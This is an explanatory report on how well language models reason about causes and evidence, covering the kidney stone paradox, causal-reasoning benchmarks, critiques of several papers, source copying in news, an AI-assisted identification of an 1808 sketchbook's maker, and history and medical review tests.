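In 1986 the British urologist C. R. Charig and colleagues published success rates for several kidney stone treatments. Treatment A below is open surgery, and treatment B removes the stone through a small puncture.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

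B looks better overall, but A did better with small stones and also with large ones. This happened because surgeons used A for most of the large stones, which are harder to treat. To estimate what would happen if everyone got the same treatment, we have to give both treatments the same mix of stones. The adjustment formula does this for a confounder *z*, here stone size:

$$P(y\mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

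Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones, so the weights *P*(*z*) are 0.51 and 0.49. For A, the formula gives 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49, or about 83 percent. For B, it gives 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49, or about 78 percent, which reverses the raw ranking. The raw rates use the same sum, but with *P*(*z* | *x*) in place of *P*(*z*), so they weight A's results by the mix of stone sizes among A's own patients, three quarters of whom had large stones.

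The numbers don't show whether this adjustment is right. Suppose the same table came from a trial that assigned treatments by coin toss, and its two rows separated patients who later caught an infection from those who didn't. Then A would cause many more infections than B, and infections would lower the success rate. Adjusting for infection would hide this harm, so the raw figures would be the correct ones and B would be the better treatment. No method that uses only the eight counts can be right in both cases, whether a statistician or a language model applies it.

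A few sentences of text can settle whether to adjust for stone size. If a report explains that doctors measured the stones first and tended to choose open surgery for the large ones, the reader knows to adjust. Text can also reveal problems that the table leaves out. Charig's comparison was historical, with open operations from 1972 to 1980 and punctures from 1980 to 1985. A careful reader would ask what else had changed in those years, since adjusting for stone size doesn't account for other changes.

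Adjustment also fails when nobody measured the confounder. In the 1980s and 1990s, many studies found much less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause, even after researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded. In 2002, a randomized trial of more than 16,000 American women found slightly more heart disease among those given a common hormone combination than among those given a placebo. The women who had chosen hormones were probably healthier in ways the earlier studies missed, although the women in the trial were also older, which may explain part of the difference in results. A model that had read everything published before 2002 could have found warnings about such unmeasured differences, but no way to correct for them.

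The kidney stone table appears in many textbooks, so a model that analyses it correctly may have memorised the answer. Three different abilities can produce good answers to causal questions: recalling causal claims that others have written, calculating with a given causal structure, and inferring an unknown cause from evidence.

### Recalling causal claims

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 about a hundred pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which caused the other. It was right 97 percent of the time, 13 points better than the best earlier method. But the earlier methods used columns of measurements, while GPT-4 was given only the names of the variables. It could also fill in about 60 percent of the missing entries when shown part of the published data set, so its training text had evidently included the test.

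In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) explain how a model could score well on such questions without inferring anything. They start from a theorem that observations cannot determine the effects of interventions without added causal assumptions. But text also contains causal claims that people established by other means, and a model can learn these. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79, and national wealth is a likely explanation. A model that has read this explanation can answer that free chocolate would not produce more laureates, without analysing any data. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models get all their correct causal answers this way, and so call the models "causal parrots".

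Zečević and colleagues concede that the conjecture is extremely hard to prove, since that would require tracing the causal facts in a model's training text. Instead they asked some models of the time questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C, with chains of up to ten variables. GPT-3 got 45 percent right, although always answering "yes" would have scored 75 percent. GPT-4 got everything right, but an earlier version of the paper was already online, and they suspected that it was in GPT-4's training data.

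Another of their tests is harder to explain as recitation, because it used causal chains of invented things, called "quab", "blaong" and "wahrg", whose effects no encyclopedia describes. After a few worked examples, GPT-4 answered all of these questions correctly, so it must at least have learned a rule about chains that it could apply to new words.

Recited knowledge is also more useful than the word "parrot" suggests. Whether to adjust the kidney stone data depends on facts that most people could learn only from others, such as how surgeons choose an operation. But a model that only recites cannot answer a causal question that nobody has answered in writing.

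### Calculating with a given structure

A causal graph represents each variable as a point and each direct effect as an arrow. If a question supplies the graph and the probabilities, its answer follows from Pearl's rules, so it counts as a formal question in this report. CLadder, a test that Zhijing Jin, Yuen Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains about 10,000 such questions, written as short stories with yes-or-no answers that a program computed. GPT-4 scored 62 percent, where guessing would score about 50. A prompt that led it through the steps of a causal calculation raised its score to 70 percent. With that prompt, it scored 83 percent on questions about observation, 67 on intervention and 62 on counterfactuals.

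Counterfactuals can be difficult even in a tiny, fully described system. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a case in which A and C both occur. C sets off D, which sets off E. C also stops A from setting off B, which would have set off E too. Most people would name C as the cause of E, although without C, E would still have happened through A and B. So checking whether the effect would have occurred anyway isn't enough to identify a cause.

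On 25 problems of this kind, an early reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 14 fully correct answers and 2 wrong ones, while OpenAI's o3-mini gave 2 fully correct answers and 12 wrong ones. The rest were partly correct. The models had to answer without stating their reasoning, and the answer key used one philosophical definition of a cause, so some answers marked wrong may reflect a different definition. Still, the large gap between two models released within months of each other suggests that learning from text is not itself the source of the difficulty.

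By 2026 models could also have a program do their calculations. *CausalDS* (2026) tests causal reasoning in AI agents that do data science. In one of its rankings, GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1 percent, with an uncertainty range from 83.6 to 99.2, and the next three models had between 73 and 79 percent. In another, GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, came first. The feedback explanation predicts high scores here, because developers can generate any number of causal graphs and let a program mark the answers, as they do with algebra exercises.

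### Inferring the structure from correlations

We can sometimes tell from a pattern of correlations which variables are causes and which are effects. A flat battery and an empty fuel tank are unrelated faults, but either will stop a car from starting. Among cars that won't start, finding fuel in the tank makes a flat battery more likely. If two variables are independent in general but become related once we know a third, and no other variables are involved, then the third is a common effect of the other two.

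Other patterns are ambiguous. Suppose A and B correlate but become independent once we know C. A may cause C, which causes B; B may cause C, which causes A; or C may cause both. All three causal graphs predict the same correlations, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish them.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a test called Corr2Cause on these principles. Each question gives a list, stated to be complete, of the correlations and independences among two to six lettered variables, and a hypothesis such as "A directly causes B". The hypothesis is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the list. The test draws on 6,325 graphs, which fall into 2,376 groups of graphs that cannot be told apart by correlations.

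About 85 percent of the test hypotheses are invalid, so a model could get 85 percent right by rejecting everything. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of valid hypotheses that a model accepts (recall) with the share of its acceptances that are correct (precision):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

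GPT-4 accepted 48 percent of the valid hypotheses, but only 21 percent of the hypotheses it accepted were valid, for an F1 of 29. Accepting every hypothesis would have scored about 26. Training on more than 200,000 examples raised the F1 of the best model, the much smaller RoBERTa, to 94.7. But its score fell to 67.9 when the researchers changed the variable names from A, B and C to Z, Y and X, and to 55.5 when they reworded the hypotheses, because it had learned much more about the wording of the questions than about causal inference.

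A standard procedure, the PC algorithm, solves these problems. It links every pair of variables, removes the links between pairs that are independent or become so given other variables, points arrows at common effects, and then works out which other arrows must follow. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, had models carry out these steps one at a time, using each answer in the next step. All five models improved, and the gains persisted when the researchers renamed variables or rephrased the questions. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better than conventional models even without such help, and that splitting the task into stages nearly tripled the scores of conventional approaches.

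This progress is on a formal version of the problem. Corr2Cause states that there are no hidden variables and that every listed correlation is exact. The first assumption failed in the hormone studies. A model could score 100 on Corr2Cause and still fail to identify whether a study measured the important confounder.

### What changes when a model can ask about interventions

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, are much more pessimistic about direct answers. On Corr2Cause, they report an F1 of 34.2 for GLM-5.1 and 32.8 for Qwen3-30B, two recent reasoning models. They then ran the same models inside a program called A-CBO. The model proposes several possible causal graphs. The program finds a question to which these graphs imply different answers, such as whether B would change if someone set A, and the model answers it. The program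 raises the probability of the graphs consistent with the model's answer, then picks the next question. With A-CBO, GLM-5.1 scored 93.2 and Qwen3-30B scored 92.1.

The program updates by Bayes' rule, assuming that the model answers one question in ten wrongly. Each answer therefore multiplies the odds of a graph that predicted it over one that didn't by 9 (0.9/0.1). After two such answers, even odds become 81 to 1. But the calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If the model has misread the list of correlations, it may make the same mistake in every answer, and the program will become confident in the wrong graph.

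Real interventions would add information. Setting A changes B if A causes C and C causes B, but not if C causes both A and B, so an experiment can distinguish two graphs that observation alone can't. In A-CBO, the variables are letters in a puzzle, and an "intervention" is another question to the same model about the same text. If the listed correlations fit both graphs, the text doesn't contain the answer to that question either. A-CBO's improvement must therefore come from dividing the problem into small questions and keeping track of the answers, much as in Sgouritsa and colleagues' prompts.

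Roy and Parbhoo also offer a proof that ordinary training cannot succeed. They treat a model as a scorer whose internal features hardly change during training, and show that the gap between its scores for a right and a wrong answer is at most

$$B\kappa\sqrt{2\delta}$$

Here *B* limits how heavily the scorer can weight its features, κ limits their size, and δ measures how different the two cases look. They argue that δ shrinks with the square of the number of variables, so doubling the variables halves the largest possible gap. But training can change a model's features, and a model that writes out the steps of the PC algorithm doesn't have to judge the whole text at once. Models also regularly notice a single wrong character that breaks a long program, which is the sort of tiny difference the proof implies they should miss.

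The paper's main illustration is also wrong. In it, a chain and a common cause can produce the same list of correlations but need opposite answers. Under Corr2Cause's rules, the same list and hypothesis always have the same answer, because a valid hypothesis must hold in both graphs.

The experimental results also call for caution. GLM-5.1 answered only 37.5 percent of questions correctly without A-CBO, whereas rejecting every hypothesis in the original test would score 85 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the better direct results for reasoning models in 2025. The paper describes a test set of 7,524 questions, but the original test set has 1,162, and 7,524 is the number of five-variable questions in the original training set. A second test, with up to 24 variables, contains only invalid hypotheses. A-CBO raised GLM-5.1's accuracy on it from 62.4 to 83.2 percent, but a program that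 always answers "no" would score 100 percent. These results are therefore weak evidence that current models can't infer causes, and even weaker evidence that choosing interventions would solve the problem.

### Causes in news and medical writing

In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced CausalProbe-2024, a test made from news published after 1 January 2024, later than the training cutoffs of the four models they studied. Each question came with a background passage and asked for the cause or effect of something. All four models did markedly worse on it than on older causal tests. On the hard version, Claude 3 Opus scored below 70 percent, and Llama 2 7B got about half the questions right.

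Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mainly retrieve causal knowledge and can't derive anything new. Because the articles were fresh, the models probably didn't recite their correct answers. But freshness may not have caused the drop, because the questions changed along with the articles. The hard version adds misleading false causes, which would make questions about old news harder too. A better test would apply the same procedure to articles from before and after each model's training cutoff. The models tested are also several generations old.

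The more recent *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 downloadable models on sentences from medicine, finance, news and other fields. The models had to detect whether a text stated a causal link and then extract the cause and the effect. The best scores were 49.6 percent for detection and 47.1 percent for extraction.

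Finding causal links in a text is a test of reading, since the causes are already in the text. "Smoking damages the lungs" counts as causal, while "The article links coffee to longevity" does not. The best detector found 66 percent of the causal links expressed within a single sentence without a word such as "caused", but only 34 percent of those it had to piece together from separate sentences. This weakness matters for anyone using such models on patient records, where one line may mention a new drug and a later line a rash.

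However, some of the scores are too low to measure reading ability. Several models scored below 5 percent on detection, a yes-or-no task on which random guessing would score far higher, so they were probably failing to give usable answers. The model best at detecting causal links scored 2.5 percent on extracting them. None of the 13 models had more than 70 billion parameters, and none was a leading model of 2026. The results are a reason for caution about small models with simple prompts, but they are weak evidence of what the best systems can do with a set of documents.

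### Does predicting words suit the discovery of causes?

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that the trouble lies in next-word prediction itself. A language model breaks the probability of a text into steps, each of which depends on all the earlier words:

$$P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots P(x_T\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{T-1})$$

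A causal graph breaks a probability up differently, so that each variable depends only on its direct causes. In their example, rain makes the ground wet, and wet ground makes people walk carefully. Once we know the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help us predict how people will walk. A language model still uses the word "rain" to predict the rest of the sentence. Chi and colleagues make a similar argument, pointing out that the order of words in a sentence often differs from the order of causes and effects.

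The argument shows that word prediction doesn't force a model to represent causes, but not that a model can't represent them. The step-by-step formula holds for every probability distribution, including one that a causal graph generated. A model that takes "rain" into account can learn that the word makes no difference once "wet" is there. Wu and colleagues also object that models distort numbers by handling them as pieces of text, but this matters less now that models can run statistical software.

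Their practical proposal is more convincing. They would use a language model to suggest which causal graphs to try, then choose between them using a statistical score computed from the data. In their experiments, this found better graphs than either conventional algorithms or earlier methods that used language models. They warn against feeding a model's causal claims into the score as established knowledge, because nobody knows how reliable those claims are. They also found that some prompts in earlier work had inflated the results by giving away part of the answer. But their proposal can't be the whole solution, because the score can't distinguish graphs that fit the data equally well. Choosing between those takes other knowledge, such as a description of how doctors assigned the treatments.

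Wolfgang Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, takes almost the opposite view of training. He compares it to the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill described in the nineteenth century. You change one circumstance, keep the others fixed, and see whether the result changes. If you flip one switch in an unfamiliar room and a lamp goes on, you have found what controls the lamp. Text can offer similar comparisons. The sentence "The English word 'dog' translates to the German" ends in "Hund". Changing "German" to "French" changes the ending, but changing "word" to "token" does not. A model that confuses these cases predicts some endings wrongly, and training corrects it.

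Pietsch extends this to causes in the world. Suppose rain always makes a street wet, and people wear raincoats on 95 percent of the occasions when it is wet. A model that predicts wet streets from raincoats will make mistakes it could avoid by using rain, so it should learn in training to ignore the raincoats. He adds that the text must vary enough to separate the candidate causes and be chosen well enough to match the world.

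The second condition is much harder to meet than the first. Pietsch shows that if a word follows a certain context with frequency *f* in the training text, and the model gives it probability *p*, then the average loss

$$-f\ln p-(1-f)\ln(1-p)$$

is lowest when *p* equals *f*. Apply this to the kidney stones. If a million patient notes mention the treatment and the outcome but not the size of the stone, the best possible predictor will expect success 83 percent of the time after B and 78 percent after A. These are the raw figures, which wrongly favour B. With raincoats, too, the argument works only if the text reports the rain. If it doesn't, the raincoats are the best clue available, and training rewards the model for using them.

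So Pietsch explains well how a model could learn which *words* make a difference. That is enough to recover a cause in the world only when the text records the relevant circumstances. If the notes do mention stone size, the same training teaches the model the success rates for each size, so it has what the adjustment formula requires. It still has to recognize that the question is about intervention and calls for the formula.

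### Learning to experiment by reading

Text also contains reports of interventions. A laboratory notebook records what the chemist changed and what happened next, and these are still experimental results when someone else reads them later. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses this point to argue against the claim that a passive learner can never learn more than correlations.

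The researchers first trained a small network to imitate an expert in a simulated system of five variables. In each round, the expert set every variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The structure changed from round to round, but in the training rounds variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network experiment for itself in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It discovered the new link and used it, with close to the best possible results. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched rules based on correlations. Follow-up tests showed that watching the variables without intervening was not enough.

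In a harder version with ten variables, only five mattered in any round, and a cue showed which. The network learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations that had never appeared in its training, so it had learned a strategy from the expert as well as facts.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on next-word prediction. It played a game with objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these features, hidden from the player, determined which object earned a reward, and the player could alter objects to find out which feature it was. Chinchilla saw four example games in which the hidden feature was always one of the same two, then played a game in which it was the third. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. This resembles the kidney stone problem, which the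 right text also settles, because an explanation shows the reader which of several possible causes an experiment has isolated.

These systems were small, simple and free of feedback loops, unlike an economy, and Lampinen and colleagues stress that learning from one's own experiments is usually more effective. Their result shows that reading can teach someone how to find a cause, but finding one in a new system still required an intervention, so the result doesn't extend to a model that can't experiment.

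Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, trained a language model with only 1.5 billion parameters to choose experiments for learning how strongly each variable in a system affects the others. The model receives a written description of a causal graph and of earlier results, and proposes which variable to set and to what value. On a simulated system of five variables, the median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard statistical method of choosing experiments. The model also learned to direct 99.8 percent of its interventions at the causes of variables that have several causes. This strategy is recommended in theory because the separate effects of such causes are hard to disentangle.

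The advantage is probably smaller than the gap between these medians. The comparison uses only five runs of one method and three of the other, and ACE's average error was 0.92 because some of its runs had much larger errors. ACE also tries four candidate interventions on the simulated system at each step and counts only the one it selects. The other three take almost no compute in a simulation, but a laboratory would have to pay for all four.

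## Inference from documents

Some empirical questions, such as who drew a picture in 1808, have to be answered from surviving documents because no experiment can settle them. Courts, journalists and intelligence agencies face many such questions. One might expect language models to do well on them, because the evidence is already text and human investigators have little else to go on.

### From a document to a fact

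A document is evidence about an event only because of how somebody came to write it. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Odds are another way to write a probability, so odds of 1 to 9 mean one chance in ten. A document *D* multiplies the odds of a claim *H* by a ratio, which compares how likely such a document would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(\text{not }H\mid D)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid \text{not }H)}$$

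The likelihood ratio depends on who wrote the document and why. A company that announces that its new drug is safe would probably have said so even if it weren't, so the ratio is close to 1 and the announcement provides almost no evidence. A private memo in which the company's chief chemist admits to a danger is much stronger evidence, because a chemist who thought the drug was safe would have had little reason to write it.

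The absence of a record can be evidence. Suppose a town's account book would have had an 80 percent chance of mentioning repairs if a fire had damaged the town's mill. If the complete book mentions none, the odds of a fire fall by a factor of five (1 divided by 0.2). If half the pages are gone, a fire would have had only a 40 percent chance of leaving a surviving mention, so the odds fall by a factor of only 1.7. To use this kind of evidence, a reader has to know what the records would normally contain and how much of them has survived.

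The denominator of the likelihood ratio depends on what else could have produced the document. A signature in the suspect's handwriting is strong evidence against the theory that a stranger signed, but weak evidence against the theory that a skilled forger did. Bayes' rule doesn't generate alternative explanations, so someone has to think of the forger before applying it.

When there are several documents, the reader also has to judge whether they are independent. Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 9 and three newspapers report it. Each report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reporters worked independently, the ratios multiply:

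$$\frac{1}{9}\times 3\times 3\times 3 = 3$$

Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75 percent. But if two of the papers copied the first, they would have printed the story whether or not it was true, so their ratios are 1. The odds then rise only to 3/9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25 percent.

Many real cases lie between these extremes. For example, a second reporter may start from the first one's story but also call a new witness. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exact values for a simple version in which each report is right 65 percent of the time and three reports from the same source agree.

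| Correlation between the reports' errors | Number of independent reports they are worth | Factor by which they multiply the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.9 |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the value of the second and third reports.

Shao and colleagues then gave four models 2,976 puzzles of this type, with all the probabilities stated, and tried adding a common instruction to count each source only once. When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly in all 744 puzzles, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044. This increase equals the full error of the rule itself, so their answers without the instruction must have been almost exactly right. The instruction made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent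 and better when they were copies.

The strongest models can combine related reports correctly when given information about how closely the reports are related. But stating the probabilities makes this a formal problem, whereas someone reading an archive or a newspaper has to infer the relationship from clues such as shared wording or a repeated mistake.

### Copied news and trusted sources

Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found near-copies of 18.9 percent of them in other outlets. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the collection and so missed many matching articles. Of the 150 matched pairs they labelled, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, and 27 were false matches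 caused by standard text such as login pages.

They also tested whether copies persuade language models. The models read false claims about invented people, which they could not check from memory, and judged each one true or false. The table gives the share of the 80 claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
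|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, since nothing in the reports distinguished the two. The figures therefore measure how easily reports persuade a model, not how well it detects lies. Three copies of one story should count for as much as a single report, but the two small models treated the copies as confirmation even with the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a single report 64 percent of the time but never accepted three copies with the note. It seems to have taken the note as a reason to disbelieve the story.

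Removing the copies beforehand worked better for the small models. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the models only one article from each group of detected copies. The share of copied lies that phi4 accepted fell from more than half to 9 percent, while its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. But the detector, which compares wording, found none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Another detector, which checks whether a later article names anyone or anything new, caught most of these rewrites but only 17 percent of the cases in which one real article had drawn on another. A system that forecasts events from news would also have trouble detecting which articles draw on others.

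Models also judge sources by type. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024) found that models of the time preferred web pages that closely matched the question and gave little weight to scientific references or a neutral tone. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when two sources conflict, models consistently favour governments over newspapers and newspapers over individuals. This is a sensible default for population figures, but not for a massacre that the government's own soldiers committed. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment with 13 downloadable models in which repeating a claim from the less credible source could reverse the models' preference.

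*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models give a claim more or less weight depending on its stated source, even when nothing confirms that the claim came from that source. It also found that models more readily adopt errors they were already inclined to make. Human readers have the same weakness, which is why historians check where a document came from before they use its contents.

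### An anonymous sketchbook

A striking case of a model drawing inferences from documents comes from the history of the Canadian fur trade. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, the historian Mark Humphries (2026) describes a sketchbook that Yale University bought in 2020. It has 84 pages, 34 of them with drawings or watercolours, and records a journey from Montreal to Fort William on Lake Superior and back in 1808. Only three drawings are dated, and the sketchbook contains no name. Humphries had spent many hours since 2022 trying to identify its maker. In the autumn of 2026, while testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, he gave the model this problem because he expected it to be impossible to solve.

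Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) describes how the model identified the author of a sketchbook as Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, a French viscount who had served in the British army, and recounts the evidence. The Montreal fur trader Joseph Frobisher noted in his diary for 6 June 1808 that Chabot had left for the interior with William McGillivray and William McKay. The sketchbook has a drawing of the Chaudière Falls, at what is now Ottawa, dated 8 June.

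This made Chabot a good candidate but didn't settle the question, since thousands of people travelled that route in the early nineteenth century and his two companions would have reached the falls when he did. The model then found a footnote in the historian Juliette Reboul's 2014 doctoral thesis that mentioned a diary Chabot had kept of the journey. The diary was on microfilm in an archive. The model predicted that it would confirm the identification, and Humphries ordered copies.

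The diary runs to about 162 handwritten pages. Its dates and places matched those in the sketchbook, but they would also have matched for anyone else in the same party. The handwriting was better evidence because the sketchbook's captions are in an unusual hand, with long-tailed *d*'s that curl back over the whole word. *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika* (2026), from the Polish site Geekweek, reports that Humphries thought the two hands looked identical, though he is no handwriting expert. The strongest evidence was the diary entry for 18 June 1808, when Chabot arrived at Fort St. Joseph. He wrote "I made a sketch" and described the same view of the fort that appears in the sketchbook.

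The prediction was a real test because it could easily have failed. If the model had picked the wrong man, his diary would probably have been in a different hand and would not have mentioned a sketch of that fort on that journey. Humphries had not seen the diary when the model named Chabot, so he could not have used it to steer the model towards Chabot. The model worked out which unread source would settle the question, but it could not read that source, so a person had to get hold of it.

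Humphries gave the same task to Claude Fable 5.2, which also named Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but did not find the diary. This shows that the first result was not a fluke of one model, but it adds little evidence that Chabot was the artist, because both models may well have relied on the same entry in Frobisher's diary.

In his article, Humphries writes that a person probably could not have replicated the work. He later told Business Insider that a person could have done it, but only by checking hundreds of names, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's report *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026). A Yale librarian welcomed the finding, though the university had not yet acted on it.

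One success shows that a model can do this kind of work, but not how often it succeeds. Humphries chose the sketchbook before he knew how the model would do, which is much better than choosing the best of many finished attempts. But people are more likely to publish a success than a failure, and nobody knows how many other anonymous manuscripts people have given to models without success. To estimate the success rate, researchers would need perhaps fifty anonymous documents whose makers are known to archivists but have never been named in print.

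### Historical problems with a checkable answer

Humphries also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a transcription of a merchant's old daybook, with 8,002 rows from 353 images of handwritten pages. The model used the arithmetic in the book to find errors in the transcription. For example, seven yards of cloth at 3 shillings and 4 pence a yard should come to 1 pound, 3 shillings and 4 pence. If a transcriber has misread the 7 as a 1, the row no longer adds up. A misread amount would also create a mismatch with the account total, unless another error cancelled it. The model checked thousands of quantities, prices and totals in a few hours. Two earlier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, had not done the job as thoroughly.

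The arithmetic here provides a quick, exact check on the numbers but not on the customers' names. If the original clerk added wrongly, an accurate transcription will fail the check, and a model that "corrects" it will make it inaccurate. When the check fails, the model therefore has to look at the image again and decide whether the clerk or the model itself made the mistake.

In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) suggests how to recognize historical problems that current models can solve. Experts should already have identified the problem, and the necessary data should be digitized and accessible. The problem should suit models' particular strengths, such as working in many languages, doing advanced mathematics or searching large collections on their own, and writing special-purpose code should help solve it. Most important, it should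 be possible to clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. Breen thinks this last condition, which applies Wei's law to history, is a key part of why models have advanced so much faster in mathematics than in the humanities.

Codebreaking fits all of these criteria. GPT-6 Astra deciphered a German army message from 10 July 1941, encrypted with the Enigma machine, that had resisted earlier attempts. A wrong key to a message of reasonable length produces gibberish, so readable German is nearly conclusive proof of success. The breakthrough came from a document, apparently a note that Frode Weierud, who studies the history of codes, had posted in July 2026 about newly found radio messages in the German federal archives, some of them in plain text. Weierud confirmed that the model's references to the archive files were correct. They were not on his website, however, and he could not tell where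 the model had read them, so how it reached the answer remains partly unknown.

Breen used GPT-6 Astra to identify a passage that Isaac Newton had freely translated into Latin from a French alchemical text. Anyone who reads both languages can compare the passages, but a resemblance between them is weaker proof than a deciphered message, because a free translation may resemble several texts and both passages may derive from a third. Breen says only that the discovery seems to be new, since it is hard to be sure that no scholar has made it before.

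Breen also asked the model about a supposedly coded book that the Elizabethan occultist John Dee wrote down with his assistant Edward Kelley, who claimed to receive it from angels. The model concluded that the book is not in code and consists almost entirely of nonsense syllables. It also found that the text became more repetitive after a certain date in Dee's diary, as if Kelley had grown lazy. Breen finds this convincing, as Kelley was probably a charlatan. But failed attempts to find a code only make it more likely that there is none, and can't confirm this the way reading a hidden message would confirm a code.

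Many of the questions historians care about most don't meet Breen's main criterion. No document is likely to prove why the Roman Empire fell in the west, and experts who have read the same sources still disagree. A model may produce good answers to such a question, but neither a historian nor a training program can easily check which answers are right.

### History examinations

Early tests of language models on history mostly measured memory. In 2024 Jakob Hauser and colleagues tested models on questions drawn from Seshat, a large databank about past societies. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46 percent, while random guessing would score 25 percent. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, found that hardly anyone had tested them on history or archaeology, and that the few studies were mainly about retrieving knowledge.

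*Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving exams in history from 2023 to 2025. Almost every question comes with texts, pictures, maps or tables to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2 percent, while the pupils who took the exams averaged 44.1 percent. The exams and answers are online, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

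The models' few failures are more informative than their average scores. On one 2024 question about the order of several sources, six of the eight models failed every time because they compared what the sources described and overlooked who had written them and when. Sources may be written in a different order from the events they describe, as when a chronicler describes a battle fifty years after someone else described a later one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 answered the question correctly, so this is a weakness of some models and not of text-trained models in general. The models also tended to place events from communist Poland in the wrong period or order.

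The essa​y marks barely depended on whether the essay argued the required side. Some topics required pupils to argue against a given thesis, but GPT-5.4 failed to do so in two thirds of its attempts. Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for the others. Training a model on such marks would reward fluent writing and do almost nothing to improve its judgment of the evidence.

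*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tested 18 models on a harder set of 400 questions about the Chinese imperial examination system. Experts wrote the questions and 10,891 marking criteria. Even the best model struggled with the complex research questions. The contrast with the Polish results suggests that school examinations have become too easy to show whether a model can reason like a good historian or only match a well-read pupil.

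### Conclusions from medical studies

Medicine has the best tests of reasoning from many documents, because teams of experts regularly publish systematic reviews, which draw conclusions from a defined set of studies. A review takes 67 weeks on average. The organization Cochrane publishes some of the most respected ones.

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked 284 questions about whether a treatment raised or lowered some outcome. The models could also answer "no difference", "uncertain" or "insufficient data". The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62 percent of the time. Models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain", because they tended to choose a definite effect. Additional medical training did not help.

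DeepSeek V3 was right 92 percent of the time when every study, taken alone, pointed to the reviewers' answer, and 41 percent when none did. Polzak and colleagues interpret this as a lack of scepticism towards weak studies. The pattern persisted when they told models to grade the quality of the evidence. But they had used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide what each study showed, so 41 percent of the time the model reached the right answer by combining studies that had not led it there individually. A good reviewer does the same with several small trials that are each inconclusive. The reviewers also had an advantage, because the models saw only the abstract for about two thirds of the studies.

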